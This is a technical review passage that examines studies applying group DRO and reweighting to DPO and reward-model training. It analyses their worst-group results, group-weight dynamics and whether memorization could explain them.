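Several studies have trained language models on preference data with objectives close to group DRO. The most direct one reported better worst-group results than ERM, another found almost no difference, and a third published only averages. Most use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. None compares different numbers of epochs. Their relevance to the overparameterization failure therefore depends on how close each came to zero training loss, and on whether memorization, label noise or slowly changing group weights could explain the results.

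### The reward model inside direct preference optimization

The last stage of RLHF usually penalizes the language model for drifting too far from a reference model, which is a copy of it from before this stage. For any reward r, the problem of maximizing the reward minus this penalty has a known solution. It multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by exp(r / β), where β sets the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

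r(x, y) = β × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt x,

where π(y | x) is the trained model's probability of writing answer y, and π_ref(y | x) is the reference model's. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so the last term cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss. DPO minimizes that loss with

Δ = β × h,

where h is log(π / π_ref) for the preferred answer minus the same quantity for the other answer. The language model therefore contains an implicit reward model, in which an answer's score reflects how much training has raised its probability.

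The two models start out identical, so Δ starts at 0 and the loss at 0.693 on every pair. With β at 0.1, a loss of 0.01 requires a Δ of 4.6 and an h of 46, so the odds of the preferred answer over the other must grow by a factor of about 10²⁰. Long answers can reach this more easily because log probabilities add up over tokens. If the other answer's probability stays the same, a 200-token answer reaches it when each token becomes 26% more probable. With one-letter answers, the whole change has to come from a single token.

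### Group Robust Preference Optimization

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applied group DRO to DPO. The method minimizes the largest DPO loss among the groups and updates the group weights as in the original group DRO algorithm. Its abbreviation, GRPO, also stands for group relative policy optimization, an unrelated reinforcement learning method.

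This algorithm samples differently, drawing each group in proportion to its size. Every group therefore gets the same number of passes, so small groups do not repeat sooner than large ones. The algorithm then multiplies both the gradient and the loss in the weight update by the total number of pairs divided by the number in the group, which is 10 for a group with 10% of the pairs. This makes the updates noisier, and the convergence bound for convex losses grows with the square root of the total number of pairs divided by the smallest group's size.

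The method also names the group in the prompt, so the model knows the group both in training and at test time, which removes much of the conflict between groups. Ramesh and colleagues prove that if the language model could represent any set of probabilities, the ordinary solution for a given reward would also solve the worst-group version of the problem. In that case, the best answers for one group would not limit the answers for another. The vanishing-loss argument uses the same reasoning.

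They propose mixing the worst-group objective with the average loss when the worst-group objective is too conservative. If half of the objective is an equally weighted average over two groups, each group's total weight is at least 0.25. They leave tuning this mixture to future work.

### Synthetic groups that no single model could fit

Ramesh and colleagues compared their method with fixed reweighting on synthetic data only. The fixed weights were inversely proportional to group size. They used 300 pairs from two groups and a model with four parameters. The true reward parameters were (1, 3, 1, 3) in one group and (3, 1, 3, 1) in the other, so no single setting suited both.

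When the groups differed only in size, with an 80:20 split, fixed weights did nearly as well as the group-robust method, and in one setup exactly as well. When the groups were equal in size but one was harder to learn, fixed weights had no effect, while the group-robust method lowered the worst-group validation loss. But in some runs with a squared loss, the group-robust method chose worse actions than ordinary training despite having a lower worst-group validation loss. The reported explanation is overfitting.

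A four-parameter model can't fit 300 pairs that follow two conflicting rules, so the training loss could not reach zero and the group weights continued to affect training. The experiment is good evidence that adaptive group weights can beat fixed ones on preference data, but only for models that can't memorize their training data.

### Five countries and a 2-billion-parameter model

The test on real data used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions that records the share of people in each country who chose each option. Ramesh and colleagues treated five countries as groups: Nigeria (572 pairs), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712). In each pair, the preferred answer was the most popular option in that country, and the other was a random alternative. The model, Gemma-2B, answered with a single letter.

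The model was first given one epoch of ordinary fine-tuning on the most popular options, then trained on the preferences with identity preference optimization, a variant of DPO. This method's loss is the square of h − 1/(2β), so it pulls h towards a fixed target instead of increasing it without limit. Over five runs, the group-robust version had lower worst-group test loss, higher worst-group accuracy and a smaller gap between the best and worst groups than the ordinary version. These results are shown in plots, without exact figures.

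The weights rose on groups 2 and 5, which had the lowest accuracy before preference training. If the groups are numbered in the order listed, these are Egypt and Japan, two of the three largest groups. The method therefore helped groups that the base model handled badly, rather than rare ones.

Group-robust training kept its advantage even though training lasted longer than one epoch. The learning rate fell only after 4,000 iterations without improvement, which is about two passes through the roughly 2,030 training pairs even at one pair per iteration. But the training loss may not have come close to zero. With β at 0.01, the target for h is 50, and the loss on every pair starts at 2,500. A single letter has to supply that entire difference, so the loss could stay high even on pairs that the model ranks correctly. The result therefore doesn't show whether the advantage would persist if the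 training loss approached zero.

The long run may have been necessary for the group weights to move apart. Their step size was 0.0000005, though the large losses partly offset this. If two groups' losses differ by 250, a tenth of the starting loss, their weight ratio reaches only 1.29 after 2,030 steps and takes about 5,500 steps to reach 2. At these settings, one pass over the data would have left the weights almost equal, and larger batches would have left them even closer.

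Other features of the experiment make the gain hard to attribute. The real-data experiment did not test fixed reweighting. After separate tuning, the group-robust runs used twice the learning rate of the ordinary runs. They lowered it when the worst-group validation loss stopped improving, while the ordinary runs used the average loss. Some of the benefit could come from that schedule. The test split held about 57 pairs for Egypt, so a single pair changes its accuracy by 1.8 points. A country with closely divided opinions would also produce harder pairs than one with clear majorities, so the heavier weights could partly reflect disagreement.

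### Group weights with a short leash

*TPO* reports a much weaker result. Its full method guards against changes in the mix of groups, the prompts, and the preferences between training and use. One variant uses only the group weights, so it closely resembles Group Robust Preference Optimization.

The main experiment used short social media texts labelled by emotion. The language model completed the first four tokens of a text eight times, and a reward model scored the completions for fear and anger. The highest and lowest scores gave the preferred answer and the other one. A clustering algorithm sorted the pairs into six groups, with training shares from 40% down to 3%. The comparison covered two small models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. Their worst-group test accuracies, in percent and averaged over three runs, were:

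| Test data | Qwen, ordinary DPO | Qwen, group weights | Llama, ordinary DPO | Llama, group weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as training | 77.78 | 77.27 | 86.19 | 87.02 |
| Equal group shares | 76.15 | 76.76 | 83.44 | 83.39 |
| Reworded prompts | 76.98 | 78.28 | 85.43 | 85.86 |
| Changed preferences | 78.16 | 79.24 | 81.42 | 81.22 |
| All three changes | 76.40 | 76.11 | 82.61 | 82.90 |

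The differences ranged from −0.5 to +1.3 points and averaged about 0.35. Many of the standard deviations between runs were around 1 point and some exceeded 2, so the group weights had little or no measurable effect.

Memorization is one possible reason, but the design suggests simpler ones. The method keeps the group weights within a fixed distance of the training shares, and the candidate limits let between 1% and 20% of the total weight move. The smallest group could therefore have at most 23% of the weight, and at most 4% under the tightest limit. The experimenters also chose the limit by average validation accuracy, so they would have rejected one that helped a small group but lowered the average.

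There was also little difference between the groups for group DRO to correct. The clusters had no known connection to a shortcut, and ordinary DPO on the Llama model already had a worst-group accuracy within 3 points of its average on the first test set. Label noise is an unlikely explanation, because the same reward model ranked every training pair and the experimenters dropped the pairs with the closest scores. The paper doesn't report the number of epochs or the final training loss for these runs, so the results can't show whether memorization was involved.

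Sampling could also matter, because the algorithm takes examples from every group at each step. If it took equal numbers from each, it would go through the smallest group about 5.6 times per epoch and the largest about 0.4 times.

Other parts of the method did more for the worst group on the Qwen model. Training on slightly perturbed prompts, with no adaptive group weights, raised worst-group accuracy on the first test set from 77.78% to 83.77%. On the Llama model, the same change made almost no difference (86.37% against 86.19%).

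The component for changed preferences is of interest because it prevents vanishing training loss directly. It adds ρ × Δ to the loss whenever Δ is positive, where ρ is the share of labels that might be wrong. The loss is then smallest at

Δ = log((1 − ρ) / ρ).

For ρ = 0.01, the loss is lowest at Δ = 4.6 and cannot fall below 0.056, similar to the effect of soft labels in Cohere's reward model training. On the Qwen model, this component alone changed worst-group accuracy by −0.3 to +2.8 points across the five test sets. The experiments did not combine it with group weights alone, so they can't show whether keeping the loss above zero makes the weights more useful.

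*TPO* also trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters for exactly one epoch on UltraFeedback, a dataset of instructions with several answers each, using the dataset's own categories as groups. But it evaluated these models only on general benchmarks, such as mathematics and instruction following, so there are no worst-group results for the runs that match the usual length of reward model training. On the smallest model, the full method averaged 28.77 over six benchmarks, and ordinary DPO averaged 28.30.

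### Three epochs on 359 pairs

*FinRegQA-EU* (Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used Group Robust Preference Optimization to improve answers about European financial regulation. The researchers had two 70-billion-parameter models answer questions that regulators had officially answered. Three language models judged the answers, and the researchers kept the 359 pairs on which all three agreed. To widen the difference within each pair, they then added errors to the worse answer, for example by swapping in the wrong law or inventing a citation.

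They trained Llama-3.2-3B with rank-16 adapters for three epochs, in batches of 16. The same three judges scored answers to 100 held-out questions from 1 to 5, and ordinary DPO averaged 2.085 and the group-robust version 2.056. Both scored 0.229 on a rule-based measure of whether the cited provisions matched the official answer. The group-robust version wrote shorter answers, averaging 200 words against 237.

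Group DRO can be expected to lower the average score slightly. The benefit would be on the worst group, but Rakhmasari and colleagues report only averages, and their main text does not define the groups. If the groups were the two regulators that supplied the questions, the smaller group would have had 63 training pairs, and a random test set of 100 would contain fewer than 20 of its questions.

The run was also too short for the group weights to have much influence. Three epochs amount to about 67 updates. With a step size of 0.01, a steady loss gap of 0.2 between two groups would produce a weight ratio of only 1.14. The training loss is also unlikely to have approached zero, because at a learning rate of 0.000005, an optimizer such as Adam could move each parameter by only about 0.0003 in 67 updates. Even with results for each group, the experiment would be a better test of slowly changing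 group weights than of memorization.

### Fixed weights on an explicit reward model

These studies all train implicit reward models. For an explicit one, the nearest evidence comes from Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, who trained Bradley-Terry reward models for users with different tastes. They compared ordinary training with reweighting and with their own method, but not with group DRO. The groups were users with common preferences and users with rare ones, in two benchmarks called Personal-LLM and DSP. P-RLHF, an earlier method, gives the reward model information about the user. The held-out accuracies, in percent, were:

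| Method | Personal-LLM, minority / majority | DSP, minority / majority |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry training | 56.67 / 87.88 | 31.47 / 78.76 |
| P-RLHF | 70.33 / 89.29 | 69.67 / 78.40 |
| Reweighting | 73.33 / 90.12 | 72.73 / 76.38 |
| Specialists and distillation | 75.00 / 91.06 | 74.47 / 78.72 |

Most of the 41-point gain in minority accuracy on DSP probably came from giving the model information about the user, not from reweighting. The ordinary model scored 31.47% on the minority, well below chance, which suggests that it applied the majority's preferences to users who wanted the opposite. Reweighting can't fix that in a model that has no information about the user. P-RLHF had that information and reached 69.67%. Compared with P-RLHF, reweighting added about 3 points for the minority on both benchmarks, while majority accuracy rose by 0.8 points on one and fell by 2.0 on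 the other. The methods may also differ in more than their weights, so these differences may not be due to reweighting alone.

The last row in the table is the new method. It first trains a specialist reward model for each group, then trains a single model to match each specialist's predictions on that group's pairs. Zhao, Ni and colleagues prove that the matching step acts like a weighted sum of the groups' ordinary gradients, plus a correction term. The weight on a group is the average of

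(specialist's probability − shared model's probability) / (1 − shared model's probability),

where both probabilities are for the preferred answer. If the specialist gives it 90% and the shared model 60%, the weight is 0.75. If both give 70%, the weight is zero, even though the loss is still 0.36.

This handles noisy groups much as subtracting a baseline does, and it has a similar weakness. A specialist that has memorized a small group's training pairs will assign nearly 100% probability to their labels, and training will keep pushing the shared model to match predictions that do not hold for new pairs. We cannot tell from held-out accuracy alone how often that happened.

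### Worst-case objectives at the policy stage

Two other approaches change the step after reward modelling, when the language model learns from the scores. According to Ramesh and colleagues, *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty et al., 2024) learns a separate reward function for each subpopulation, then trains one language model to maximize the lowest of the resulting rewards. The worst-case objective therefore uses only the scores from reward models that are already trained. A reward model for a small group can still overfit its few preference pairs, and the later max-min step cannot correct the error.

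*Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (Zheng, Shen et al., 2023) uses an ordinary reward model and no group labels. During reinforcement learning, a classifier divides the language model's answers into two groups to maximize the difference in their average returns. The language model then learns to raise the average return while keeping the variance between the groups small. The method also relaxes the penalty for drifting from the original model on answers unlikely to belong to the better-performing group.

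In tests with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and Anthropic's preference data, GPT-4 preferred the new method's answers to helpfulness prompts in 29.5% of comparisons with standard reinforcement learning, preferred the standard method's answers in 6.7%, and rated the rest as ties. These win rates are averaged over prompts, so they do not measure performance on the worst group. Memorized preference pairs play no direct part during reinforcement learning, because the language model keeps writing new answers. But Zheng and colleagues balance returns based on the reward model's scores, so if the reward model scores good short answers too low, equal returns would not mean equally good answers.

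### What remains untested

None of these studies trained an explicit Bradley-Terry reward model with group DRO and compared its worst-group accuracy with both ERM and fixed reweighting. They defined groups by country, cluster of similar text or kind of user, not by a shortcut such as length, and in the survey experiment the prompt named the group. A model can't rely on a length shortcut and memorize the exceptions if the data contain no such shortcut, so even a long training run on these groups might not reproduce the failure seen on CelebA.

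These studies also used small models when they compared adaptive group weights alone with ERM and reported worst-group results. The largest language model in those comparisons had 2 billion parameters, and many reward models are much larger.
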